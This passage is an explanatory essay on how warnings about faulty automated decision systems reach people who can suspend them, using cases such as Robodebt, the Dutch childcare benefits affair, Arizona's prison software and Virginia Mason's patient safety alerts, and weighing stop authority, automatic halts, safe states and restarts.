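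A technical fault report may reach someone with access to the software within hours. But technicians usually check whether the software meets its specification. Robodebt's income averaging worked as designed, so a help desk could have closed a report about it without finding a fault. When the rule is wrong, the report also has to reach whoever is responsible for the rule. It helps if the reviewer includes a few case numbers, the result the system gave, the correct result and the law or policy that makes it correct.

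Compliance officers in European trading firms must be able to reach someone who can cancel the firm's orders, which is unusually good access. In many other organisations, they write advice and someone else decides what to do with it.

An oversight committee can be quicker because the people who hear the warning can also act on it, as they can at the University of Michigan's hospital. But if the committee meets only once a month, someone needs the power to act between meetings.

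Unions, regulators and protected disclosure matter most when managers do not respond. Oversight bodies have very different powers. The Australian Ombudsman could only make recommendations about Robodebt, while regulators under the EU AI Act can order an organisation to stop using a system.

### Sandra Palmen's memo of March 2017

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly stopped parents' benefits or demanded that they repay large sums. The government resigned over it in January 2021. In September 2016 Sandra Palmen became the first technical coordinator at Toeslagen, then the tax authority's benefits directorate. A technical coordinator was a specialist who advised on how staff applied the law. This account draws mainly on PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned.

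Toeslagen had stopped the benefits of families who used a particular childminding agency, because it suspected fraud. The Dutch Ombudsman later put the number at 232 families. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, the court that hears final appeals in such cases, ruled in favour of one of the parents. Two days later Palmen put her advice to the management team in writing:

- Toeslagen should uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation through a settlement, in which they would give up further objections and appeals.
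- It should reconsider its processes and coordinate them better.
- It should adopt the recommendations she expected from the Ombudsman, who was already investigating.

Palmen wrote that Toeslagen had stopped the benefits on the wrong legal ground, left objections unanswered for two years and acted reprehensibly. She still believed that the case against the childcare agency was strong. In 2019 a team leader who reviewed the file concluded that the investigation of the agency had been too poor to justify how Toeslagen then treated the parents. The situation was therefore even worse than Palmen thought, but she had recognised that something had gone badly wrong without knowing this.

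#### Who received it

On 13 March Palmen emailed the memo to the management team member she reported to. That member forwarded it to a colleague, who replied that this was becoming a very big issue and that the director needed to know as soon as possible.

The colleague also suggested changing the sentence in which Palmen said she had not been involved in the decision to appeal and would have advised against it. The colleague proposed writing instead that a different choice "could/should" have been made. The edit made the memo more tactful but removed the information that Toeslagen had not consulted its own specialist.

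The director received the edited memo the same day, and the management team discussed it at an away day on 14 March. The memo had taken one day to reach the people who ran Toeslagen, so slow escalation was not the problem at this stage.

#### What followed

The management team set up two working groups. One redesigned the decision process and finished its new process charts in June 2018. The other looked for a solution with a lawyer who represented some of the parents.

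The second group objected to part of Palmen's advice because it thought parents would lose out if they gave up their right to appeal. But Toeslagen also insisted that parents supply evidence before it would compensate them. The lawyer wanted a single sum for all the parents and pointed out that demands for documents had already caused many problems. In June 2017 the lawyer asked to suspend the talks. After the Ombudsman published a critical report in August, Toeslagen tried to revive them but failed.

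Palmen had left in May, partly because she disagreed with her role's position in the organisation. The person best placed to ask what had happened to the advice was therefore gone within about two months.

The director told PwC that the memo agreed with the court's ruling and the Ombudsman's investigation, which carried more political and administrative weight. The director also said that Toeslagen had already ended some of the practices Palmen criticised, such as stopping payments before examining parents' evidence. The director did not discuss the memo with the head of the tax authority, preferring to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

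This explains why the memo went no higher, but it is a weak reason for waiting. Two outside bodies had similar concerns, which made Palmen's advice more credible, and ending the practice for new cases did not help parents who had already lost their benefits. At a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the chair said that the tax authority had not followed the advice to compensate parents. That was the outcome, although the management team did try to negotiate.

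#### How the memo disappeared

PwC found no evidence that anyone sent the memo outside Toeslagen before June 2019. It had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody gave it to the management team's secretary for filing.

The memo resurfaced when Menno Snel, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, asked whether anyone had raised doubts earlier. Officials referred to it in a draft factsheet but left the factsheet out of the final set. PwC could not find a clear explanation, but officials it interviewed thought the likely reason was that the memo had never reached the ministry's senior officials.

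In 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the ministry employee who was collecting documents for a parliamentary inquiry. The employee did not pass it on, because the request covered only documents that had reached the deputy head of the tax authority or someone more senior. Members of parliament obtained the memo in October 2020, after finding the reference to it in the draft factsheet.

Palmen's warning had stalled, so it did not meet the criteria people used to search for earlier warnings. An organisation that searches only the papers its leaders received will not find out how many warnings failed to reach them.

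Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. De Kruif reports in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet* that an internal memo from September 2025 warned that affected parents were not getting all the relevant documents. Her ministry confirmed that the memo never reached her.

### Which harms came from staff and which from the risk model?

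Palmen's memo concerned decisions that people had made. The investigation of the childminding agency began with reports from municipal health services, and Toeslagen decided to stop the benefits of the agency's clients.

Toeslagen also used an automated decision system, the risk classification model. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new applications for childcare and rent benefits and changes to existing ones. Staff then checked the ones with the highest scores and decided what each person should receive.

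| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| Parents lost benefits because of suspicions about their childminding agency | Enforcement policy and staff decisions |
| Parents lost a whole year's benefit because they had not paid part of their own contribution | A strict interpretation of the law, which the Council of State departed from in March 2017 |
| People lost benefits after missing a request for documents, without getting a reminder | Staff practice |
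| Toeslagen disproportionately checked single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality | The risk model |
| New applicants waited for their money during a manual check | The model's selection, combined with the rule that payment had to wait |

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by Toeslagen itself, is the best evidence on how these harms overlap. The model selected almost 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of these cases. About 5,500 of these people, or 7%, are also officially recognised victims of the benefits affair.

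The study compared how staff treated 1,200 applications selected by the model and 1,200 selected in other ways. It found no sign that staff treated the model's selections more harshly. Among childcare cases in which people had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of the 221 cases selected by the model and 14 of the 197 selected in other ways. Most people in both groups got no reminder, which suggests that the harshness came from general practice.

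In this study, Toeslagen investigated its own conduct, although two outside professors checked the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefits proved unsuitable, so the childcare half of the study is more informative. By design, the study did not assess whether individual selections or decisions were correct.

Even if staff treated everyone alike after selection, the model determined who faced a strict check. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Toeslagen's management team permanently stopped the model that month because it did not comply with EU data protection law.

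The same management team, though perhaps with different members, had received Palmen's memo three years earlier. The team had the power to suspend the model, but doing so in 2017 would have done little for the parents she wrote about. Those parents needed Toeslagen to suspend an enforcement practice and reverse its past decisions. A reviewer who reports only a fault in the software may therefore miss a policy that causes more harm.

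### Release dates in Arizona's prisons

Software in Arizona could not apply a law that the state's governor signed in June 2019. The law let certain prisoners convicted of nonviolent offences earn earlier release by completing programmes such as addiction treatment. It raised the release credit from one day for every six days served to three days for every seven, according to StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars*.

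Suppose someone has a 1,000-day sentence and earns credit at the same rate throughout. At the old rate, they leave after about 857 days, having earned 143 days of credit. At the new rate, they leave after 700 days, having earned 300. If the prison uses the old rate by mistake, it holds them about 157 days too long.

The state's prison software, ACIS, could calculate credits only at the old rate and could not identify which prisoners qualified for the new one. The software's rule was wrong, and anyone who knew the law could prove it with a single prisoner's file.

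#### What employees reported

Prison Legal News' *Whistleblowers* reprints a February 2021 investigation by KJZZ, a local radio station. It relies on employees who feared retaliation and spoke anonymously. They described several warnings:

1. Before ACIS went live in November 2019, everyone associated with the rollout begged the deputy director, Joe Profiri, to postpone it.
2. Staff then raised the release-credit problem internally for more than a year. Profiri and the chief information officer, Holly Greene, had known about it since 2019.
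3. In October 2020 employees sent the department's leaders a written report, which explained that the new calculation was "not in ACIS at all".
4. When the software still had not been corrected, they went to the press.

If this account is right, the warnings reached people senior enough to postpone the rollout or make the repair a priority. The employees blamed poor leadership, but they also described practical reasons for the delay. Before the launch, leaders told them the department had spent too much money to go back. A repair would take about 2,000 hours of programming, roughly a year's work for one person, and the employees thought the legislature should have funded it. The project was already millions of dollars over budget, which a department spokesperson had earlier attributed to poorly defined requirements.

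#### The department's account

The Arizona Department of Corrections confirmed that ACIS did not calculate release dates under the new law, and said it was working with the supplier to update the software. Meanwhile, staff calculated the dates by hand and entered the results. The department denied that it had held anyone past their release date.

The department had found 733 prisoners who might be eligible for a programme but were not in one, and said they would get places as these became available. They still had to complete a programme to earn the extra credit, so the figure does not show that 733 people stayed in prison too long. But employees thought the department had found only a small part of the eligible group, mostly prisoners who already knew about the law or whose families had pressed their case.

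The central claim that hundreds of people were overdue for release therefore rests on anonymous sources, and the department's denial depends on manual work that its employees considered unreliable. Someone could have tested both by recalculating the release date of every prisoner who had completed an eligible programme.

#### Would suspending the software have helped?

Suspending the release-date function would not have been enough, because the department also needed a reliable way to find everyone who qualified for the new credits. Staff were already calculating those credits by hand, which provided a partial fallback. Searching prisoners' records manually and adding staff to do the calculations would probably have helped more than turning the function off.

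The workaround also made the fault easier to tolerate. Managers could say that staff were dealing with it, even though the employees doing the work thought the workaround was inadequate. Managers who accept a manual workaround could set a date for the repair and regularly check how many cases the workaround misses.

Employees could not correct some other errors in ACIS at all. In one case, staff knew that a disciplinary action on a prisoner's record was an error but had no way to remove it, and the prisoner could not make phone calls for 30 days.

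### How alerts work at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, has a much more direct channel. Patient Safety Learning's *10 lessons for speaking up* puts its workforce at 5,000, including 500 doctors. Before 2002, staff reported mistakes on forms that often sat untouched for months. A 2002 survey found that most employees feared punishment if they reported their own mistakes.

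The hospital's leaders had visited Toyota in Japan, where they saw workers stop the assembly line. They introduced Patient Safety Alerts in 2002, based on the same idea. The process has changed over the years, but its main steps are:

1. An employee notices that a patient has come to harm, or could do so.
2. The employee stops the unsafe activity and reports it by phone or online. According to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009), reporting a danger is compulsory.
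3. A senior person responds. At the start, this had to be an executive, and the chief executive, Gary Kaplan, asked every member of the executive committee to drop other work when an alert came in.
4. The hospital classifies the alert by severity as red, orange or yellow.
5. The people responsible investigate and correct the cause.

Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a book chapter on the system, describes what happened when an executive disagreed with the person who raised an alert. In the early years, only significant events qualified. An executive could not dismiss an alert alone, because a dispute over whether an event was serious enough went to the head of quality, Cathie Furman, and then to Kaplan if Furman was unsure.

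These disputes took so much time that they delayed corrections. In February 2005 the hospital abandoned the threshold and began to treat every event that affected a patient's safety or wellbeing as an alert. About 1% of alerts were red, 8% orange and the rest yellow. Red alerts cover serious or life-threatening harm, and orange alerts often involve several departments. A yellow alert can be about something as minor as an out-of-date sandwich or a slow lift.

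In one early case, a nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests the hospital required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to start the treatment anyway. She called the head of cancer services, who told the doctor that she was right, and the doctor then verbally abused her on the phone. She reported this too, and the head of cancer services raised an alert. The hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. The nurse could not take the doctor off duty herself, but she could reach someone who could with one phone call.

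#### What the hospital measured

Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports that the hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014. That is an average of roughly 350 a month over about twelve years. By the end of 2014 the monthly average had reached 879, or about one for every six employees. If the earlier shares still applied, around nine of those 879 alerts would have been red, 70 orange and 800 yellow.

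The hospital collected these figures itself, and they measure reporting, so they do not show that fewer patients came to harm. More alerts may mean that staff feel safer reporting problems, that the online form is easier to use, or that more things are going wrong.

*Washington Health System Scores High in Safety and Quality* reports that the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that grades hospitals, had repeatedly given Virginia Mason an A for safety. But the grades cover the whole hospital, which had also spent about 20 years applying other methods from Toyota, so they don't measure how much the alerts contributed.

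There is stronger evidence that a large organisation can handle hundreds of alerts a month. An executive can hardly attend to each one in person, and the institute describes a later version in which leaders deal with problems directly with their own teams. The severity levels make the volume manageable by reserving the most urgent response for a few cases.

A benefits agency could use similar alert levels for its reviewers. A reviewer might raise a yellow alert for one wrong refusal, an orange alert for several with the same cause, and a red alert for a rule that appears unlawful. Red alerts would go straight to someone who can suspend the system. Counting minor alerts together would also let the agency detect a raised error rate. But the agency would need a fallback before it could promise such a quick response.

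### Serious incidents and whistleblowers under the EU AI Act

The law can require an organisation to pass certain warnings on. Under the EU AI Act, an incident involving a high-risk system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply
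- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The last category matters most for decision systems. A single miscalculated benefit would probably not qualify, but a system that unlawfully discriminated against applicants could.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The provider must report to the regulator as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or ten if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

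The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling a system that poses a serious risk. Without the deployer's own duty to suspend, a system could keep running for about three weeks after the provider learned of a serious incident. The deadlines start only once the organisation knows about the problem, and the Act does not prescribe how a reviewer's concern should reach the person who files the report.

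If managers do nothing, the reviewer may be able to make a protected disclosure. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal reporting channel, but a reviewer can also go directly to a competent authority. The directive protects people who reasonably believed their information was true, even if they were mistaken. An employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for the report. If a case over a whistleblower's treatment goes to court, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for treating them badly.

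The internal channel must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. This is slow for a running system: in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 8%, the system would make about 4,800 wrong decisions in 60 working days, before any overrides. Receiving the report also doesn't give a person the power to suspend the system. Protected disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a fast internal alert, but it makes it riskier for managers to ignore or punish someone who has raised one.

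The protection also depends on what the reviewer reports. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so a faulty system may not yet breach them. The directive also covers some other areas of EU law, including data protection. A Dutch employee who today reported the risk model's use of nationality could rely on the directive's coverage of data protection, even if the AI Act did not apply.

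### French works councils that suspended AI tools

In France, employee representatives have persuaded courts to suspend AI tools at work. Companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council, which employees elect, before introducing new technology. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) explains that the council's opinion is advisory, but the company may not proceed with the project during the consultation.

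| Court and date | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | AI applications in a pilot phase | The company should have consulted the council |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at a press group | Use suspended |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Two tools for managing employees' skills | Rollout suspended |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation needed |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | Chatbots and an editorial assistant at a media company | Use suspended |

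In the first Nanterre case, the company argued in effect that a pilot did not require consultation. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the court disagreed because some of the tools had been in use for several months. This limit is useful because a company could otherwise avoid consultation by calling a system a pilot indefinitely.

The Créteil order required the company, Infopro Digital, to turn off all the generative AI tools it had given employees until the consultation ended, or pay €1,000 for each day it failed to comply, according to the journalists' union SNJ. The Paris Court of Appeal's May 2026 ruling may concern the same dispute. The court held that a technology can be new to a company even if already common elsewhere, and that it did not matter that some employees had used AI tools on their own initiative.

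The second Nanterre case shows how a court decides whether a tool changes people's work. Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) concerned CS Group France, a technology company with 2,241 employees, which was replacing the software that stored employees' skills and generated their CVs. The company argued that the replacement was not a new technology, because the old software already used AI.

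The court accepted that the old software used AI, but found that the new tools would affect people differently. Only two business units had used the old software, while the new tools would cover everyone. Managers would also use the data for annual reviews and project assignments. The court ordered the company to consult the works council and suspend the rollout until it had done so.

The works council first asked for a suspension on 17 September 2025, and the order came more than four months later. The company had voluntarily paused the rollout while it waited for the ruling. Otherwise employees could have been using the tools during those months. The penalty for ignoring both orders was also modest, at €500 a day for each order for at most 90 days, or €90,000 in total.

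Works councils sometimes lose in court. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* describes the Paris ruling of February 2026 as confirming that a company does not have to consult its council about every AI tool it gives employees.

All the suspensions in the table depended on a failure to consult, and the courts did not have to find that a tool made mistakes. A works council could therefore use this route to stop a tool that worked perfectly, but not a faulty one that the company had introduced after proper consultation. The cases also concern effects on employees, so if a tool wrongly refused benefits to the public, those errors alone would not give the council this claim.

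A council can still use a consultation to ask for a better way to report faults. CSE F3 (2026), a works council at the French public broadcaster, unanimously asked management in May 2026 for a formal process to receive and deal with staff alerts about Overdrive, a new production system. It also asked for regular crisis exercises in the control room, because Overdrive would leave fewer people to cope when something went wrong. A council at a benefits agency could make the same request and ask who could suspend the agency's decision system after an alert.

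## Should any reviewer be able to stop the whole system?

If every reviewer could stop the system, a reviewer who noticed a fault could act without first alerting anyone else. But one mistaken reviewer could then delay thousands of correct decisions. An organisation could instead give the power to a named officer, have the system halt automatically at a set threshold, or leave the decision to an outside authority. It can also combine these arrangements, because they suit different kinds of fault.

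### Every reviewer may stop

The best argument for letting any reviewer stop the whole system is that the person who sees the fault can act on it immediately. Robodebt's compliance officers could prove from a single file that a debt was false, but they had to persuade people who had not read the file.

Railways once gave many of their staff this kind of power. Perez describes the 1898 rules of London's Metropolitan Railway, under which drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others carried small explosive charges called detonators. Anyone who found the line blocked could clip one to the rail without the signalman's permission, and a driver who ran over it had to stop.

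Letting anyone stop a system also leads to false stops. Greater Anglia, an English train operator, counted 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Reviewers are less likely to stop a system out of malice, since a log would identify them, but they will make honest mistakes. With the single-month threshold described earlier, 50 reviewers would raise about one false alarm a month.

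Reviewers may also fail to use the power, since many workers with stop-work authority say they would not use theirs. It helps if people know they have it. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to press the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but reviewers would need similar reminders.

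### A named officer decides

After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. An agency could similarly let every reviewer recommend suspending the system but give one officer the power to decide.

The officer can compare reports from many reviewers, check whether the fallback has enough staff, and stop only the affected function. This arrangement fails if the officer is away, dismisses the concern, or has a reason to keep the system running. The head of the department that ran Robodebt did not act on a clear warning. An agency can reduce this risk by naming a deputy, setting a deadline for a written answer, and letting reviewers appeal a refusal to someone outside the officer's chain of command.

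Reviewers also need to know that the officer has received their warning. On modern trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that people can get out safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoky carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed down onto the track.

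### The system halts automatically

An automatic halt does not depend on anyone's courage, which matters because people often continue when they are required to stop. Perez cites aviation research which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to abandon all of them. Chemical plants therefore have sensors that trigger a shutdown when, for example, the pressure passes a limit.

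A decision system could halt when reviewers' combined weekly error count passes a limit. In the earlier example, 50 reviewers check about 2,500 cases a week and normally find about 50 errors. After the faulty update, they would find about 112. With a limit of 80, the system would almost certainly halt in the first full week of the fault, and chance alone would halt it less than once a century.

An automatic limit for halting the system is reliable only if the mix of cases stays the same. A recession could bring many unusual claims and halt the system just when the agency has the fewest staff to spare. The limit also misses anything it does not measure and any fault present since launch. Managers who want to avoid a halt could raise the limit, so someone outside their team should have to approve any change.

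### An outside authority decides

A regulator or court has less to gain from keeping a faulty system running than the organisation that runs it, and it can act when that organisation's leaders refuse. It may also be able to act across several organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures can arise between AI agents belonging to different organisations, where no single organisation controls the whole.

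Outside authorities have very different powers. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for an order. The US environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to 60 days, if going to court first is impracticable.

These authorities depend on others for information and can be slow or imprecise. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

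Courts can also overturn a broad stop. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government imposed a six-month ban on deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the ban, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government then issued a second ban with much the same effect. An outside authority is useful as a last resort, but an agency that relies on one may leave a faulty system running for weeks.

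### How oversight can be divided into layers

Besides the real-time and systemic oversight described earlier, Gaube and colleagues include a compliance layer, in which people enforce laws and contracts. The researchers applied this framework to four examples:

| Setting | What the person closest to the case can do | Who can stop more than one output |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A hiring manager can ignore the AI's assessment of an applicant | Technicians and compliance officers |
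| Radiology | A radiologist can override the AI's reading of a scan | Senior staff, who can also suspend it for certain conditions only |
| Air traffic control | A controller can reject a recommendation | Controllers and supervisors, who can disable a faulty function |
| Automated insulin delivery | A person with diabetes can override a dose | The same person, who can switch to manual control at any time |

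In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, and can lower their scores. A manager who notices a bad recording can assess that applicant without the AI. But only results combined across applicants can show that a whole group is getting lower scores, and the technicians and compliance officers who see those results can stop the scoring.

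People on the front line have the strongest claim to the power to stop a system when they can see the fault, have little time to act and can take over the work themselves. Insulin users can stop automated dosing because they bear the consequences and can dose manually. Air traffic controllers can also work without a faulty function, and they may have very little time. A hiring manager has more time, sees fewer of the relevant results, and would disrupt other managers' work by stopping the system.

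These examples are the researchers' illustrations, so they do not show how well the division works in practice. Filling in the framework for the hiring case did show a risk that two designated overseers might each leave the decision to the other. An agency that gives several people the power to stop a system should still make one of them responsible for deciding.

### The case against relying on one human overseer

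Perez argues that a single human overseer is a weak safeguard. People tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and some override it when it is right. They also lose concentration when they monitor something that seldom needs them, as someone waiting to stop a system must do. If they miss a fault, they may take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Perez adds that some stops do not need a human, because a machine can stop itself and then call someone.

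This is a good argument for adding automatic limits and other people, but human judgement is still needed. Someone has to choose the limits, and no sensor would have detected that Robodebt's averaging was unlawful.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. As a result, the policies can make a bad system look safe and shift the blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

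His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide experimental evidence that staff can oversee it. The experiments would first involve members of the public, then the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

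Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement about a single output, so his criticism applies most directly to overrides. His proposal covers adoption and later monitoring, but he does not say who should suspend a system that develops a fault after approval. An agency could name that person in its written case and show in a drill that they can stop the system. Approval also depends on honest information. Ministers approved Robodebt without seeing the legal objection to it.

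### When is it worth stopping?

A simple calculation shows how much evidence should justify a stop. Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 4.5%, and each wrong decision causes 100 units of harm. The fault then adds an average of 2.5 units of harm per case. Handling a case manually avoids this added harm but causes 0.5 units of harm through delay.

If *p* is the probability of a fault, stopping is worthwhile when *p* × 2.5 is greater than 0.5, so *p* must exceed 20%.

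This calculation assumes that:

- nobody reviews these cases before the decisions take effect
- staff working by hand make errors in 2% of cases, like the system in normal times
- the fallback has enough staff
- stopping and restarting have no other costs.

Suppose that faults are present in 1% of months, and that one reviewer raises the alarm after finding at least 9 errors in 200 cases. In 10,000 months, 100 would have a fault, and the reviewer would raise the alarm in about 54 of them. The other 9,900 months would produce about 210 false alarms. The probability of a fault after one alarm is therefore 54 out of 264, or about 20%, which is only just enough to justify a stop.

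If the system decides 1,000 cases a day, leaving it on for a day after one alarm causes an average loss of about 500 units. The table compares this with the loss from stopping it.

| Delay cost per case | Cost of a one-day stop | Probability needed | Best response to one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 4% | Stop at once, then investigate |
| 0.5 | 500 | 20% | Nearly even, so check with a colleague |
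| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | Keep running and pool evidence first |
| 2 | 2,000 | 80% | Keep running unless the pooled evidence is strong |
| 3 | 3,000 | Over 100% | Correct the fault while the system runs |

A reviewer can learn a lot by checking with just one colleague. If the colleague has checked another 200 cases and also found at least 9 errors, the probability of a fault rises to about 87%. If the colleague found fewer than 9, it falls to about 11%. Where reviewers already record the errors they find, this check could take minutes.

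The 20% figure applies only if the reviewer knows nothing about colleagues' results. If 49 colleagues have each checked the same number of cases and none has found 9 errors, a general fault is extremely unlikely.

#### Comparing the reviewers with the officer

Suppose any of 50 reviewers can stop the whole system, and each false alarm stops it for one day. One false alarm a month would then cause about 500 units of harm a month. An officer who pools the reviewers' counts would avoid most of these stops but might react more slowly. Each day of delay during a fault causes 2,500 units of harm, but if new faults appear in only 1% of months, each day of delay adds an average of 25 units a month. On these assumptions, the officer could take up to 20 working days longer than the reviewers and still cause less harm overall.

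If new faults appear in 10% of months, the officer can take only two days longer. So an agency that often changes its software needs a quicker officer or should rely more on its reviewers.

These figures concern raised error rates, but a reviewer may be able to prove from one file that a rule is wrong. Once a second person has checked the proof, a fault is almost certain, and pooling counts would only waste time. The two of them still need to estimate how many people the rule affects, since a rare error might not justify stopping the whole system.

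The calculation is therefore a reason not to let every reviewer in a large agency stop the whole system because of a high error count. It supports a quick stop when someone can prove that a rule is wrong, when delay does little harm, or when an office has only one or two reviewers. The cost figures are invented, and people will disagree about how to compare a late payment with a wrongful debt. An agency should settle this before a fault appears, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running.

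### What is a safe state when waiting is also harmful?

The EU AI Act does not define the safe state in which a high-risk system must halt. Turning off the power is dangerous for some machines. Perez gives the example of a freight train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters shut down its locomotive after a fire, as railway instructions directed. But the running engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the handbrakes alone could not hold the train. It rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

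A benefits system can also do harm after it stops. If it decides new claims, people may go without money for food or rent. Letters already in the queue may still go out, and debt collectors may continue to work from files they received the day before. A safe state has to cover all of these:

| Type of decision | If the system simply stops | A safer interim arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| New benefit claims | Claimants receive nothing | Staff decide urgent claims first, and others get a provisional payment |
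| Reviews of current benefits | Some payments may end automatically | Payments continue at the last confirmed rate |
| Debts and penalties | Collection may continue | The agency holds unsent letters and pauses collection |

Provisional payments will sometimes go to people who do not qualify. If 90 of every 100 new claimants are entitled to a benefit, paying everyone would give money to 10 people who do not qualify, while paying nobody would leave 90 people without money they are owed. For most benefits, a mistaken payment is easier to put right than a missed one.

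If the agency later demands provisional payments back, people who have already spent the money could face new debts. The agency should therefore decide beforehand whether it will recover the payments, and tell people its decision when it pays them. It may also need a change in the law to make such payments.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to keep essential services at a defined minimum during an AI-related interruption. For a benefits agency, the minimum could be paying claimants enough for food and rent within a few days. This is more realistic than promising to process every claim at normal speed.

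### Partial stops, manual fallback and temporary pauses

#### Partial stops

Stopping only some cases can be worthwhile when stopping the whole system is not. In the earlier example, a fault in one type of scan affects 5% of cases and raises their error rate by 10 percentage points. This adds 10 units of harm per affected case, so stopping only those cases is worthwhile once the probability of a fault exceeds 5%. Averaged over all cases, the fault adds only 0.5 units of harm per case, which is no more than the harm from the delay, so stopping the whole system would gain nothing even if the fault were certain.

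If staff cannot tell how far a fault extends, they may have to stop more of the system at first, then narrow the stop as they learn more.

#### Manual fallback

A manual fallback can replace the system for longer, but only if it has enough staff. With ten people instead of the 20 needed in the earlier example, the backlog grows by 500 cases a day. After five days, a new case waits five days. If each day of waiting does 0.5 units of harm, the delay then does 2.5 units of harm per case, as much as the fault itself. With half the staff it needs, the agency should not keep the whole system off for more than about five days, even if the fault is certain.

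Staff can put urgent cases first, but this does not shorten the total wait. They also need to keep practising deciding cases by hand, because people who rarely do it may forget how. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic control organisations have basic backup systems that do just enough to let all aircraft land safely.

#### Pauses that lapse

A temporary pause lets a reviewer act before the officer has studied the evidence. For example, a reviewer with proof that a rule is wrong could pause one type of decision until the end of the next working day. By then, the officer would have to confirm, narrow or end the pause, or it would lapse.

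The time limit on a pause keeps a reviewer's mistake from causing a long backlog, but it also lets a reluctant officer restart a faulty system by doing nothing. To prevent this, the agency could require a written reason for letting a pause lapse and automatically notify the officer's superior.

For debts and penalties, it may be better for a pause to continue until someone decides to end it, because waiting another week to collect a debt usually does little harm. A pause on new claims should be more likely to lapse, unless the agency can make provisional payments.

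Proposals for emergency government powers contain similar ideas. Perez suggests that an order to interrupt AI agents should give reasons, say when the activity may resume, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the company would have to obey the order while waiting for an answer.

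### Who restarts the system, and what must they know?

The officer who confirms a suspension can also decide when to end it, but should rely on tests by someone outside the team that runs the system, because that team may be under pressure to clear the backlog. The reviewer who reported the fault should see the test results, because that person knows which mistake to look for.

A suspended system can sometimes resume before everything that went wrong has been explained. US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, and later grounded the 737 MAX. They let each aircraft fly again once airlines had made specified corrections, without setting a return date or requiring the accident investigation to finish first.

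Before restarting a decision system, someone must at least establish which cases the fault affects, when it began, and whether the correction works. Otherwise, restarting it may only bring the fault back, as happened after the 2017 Robodebt pause.

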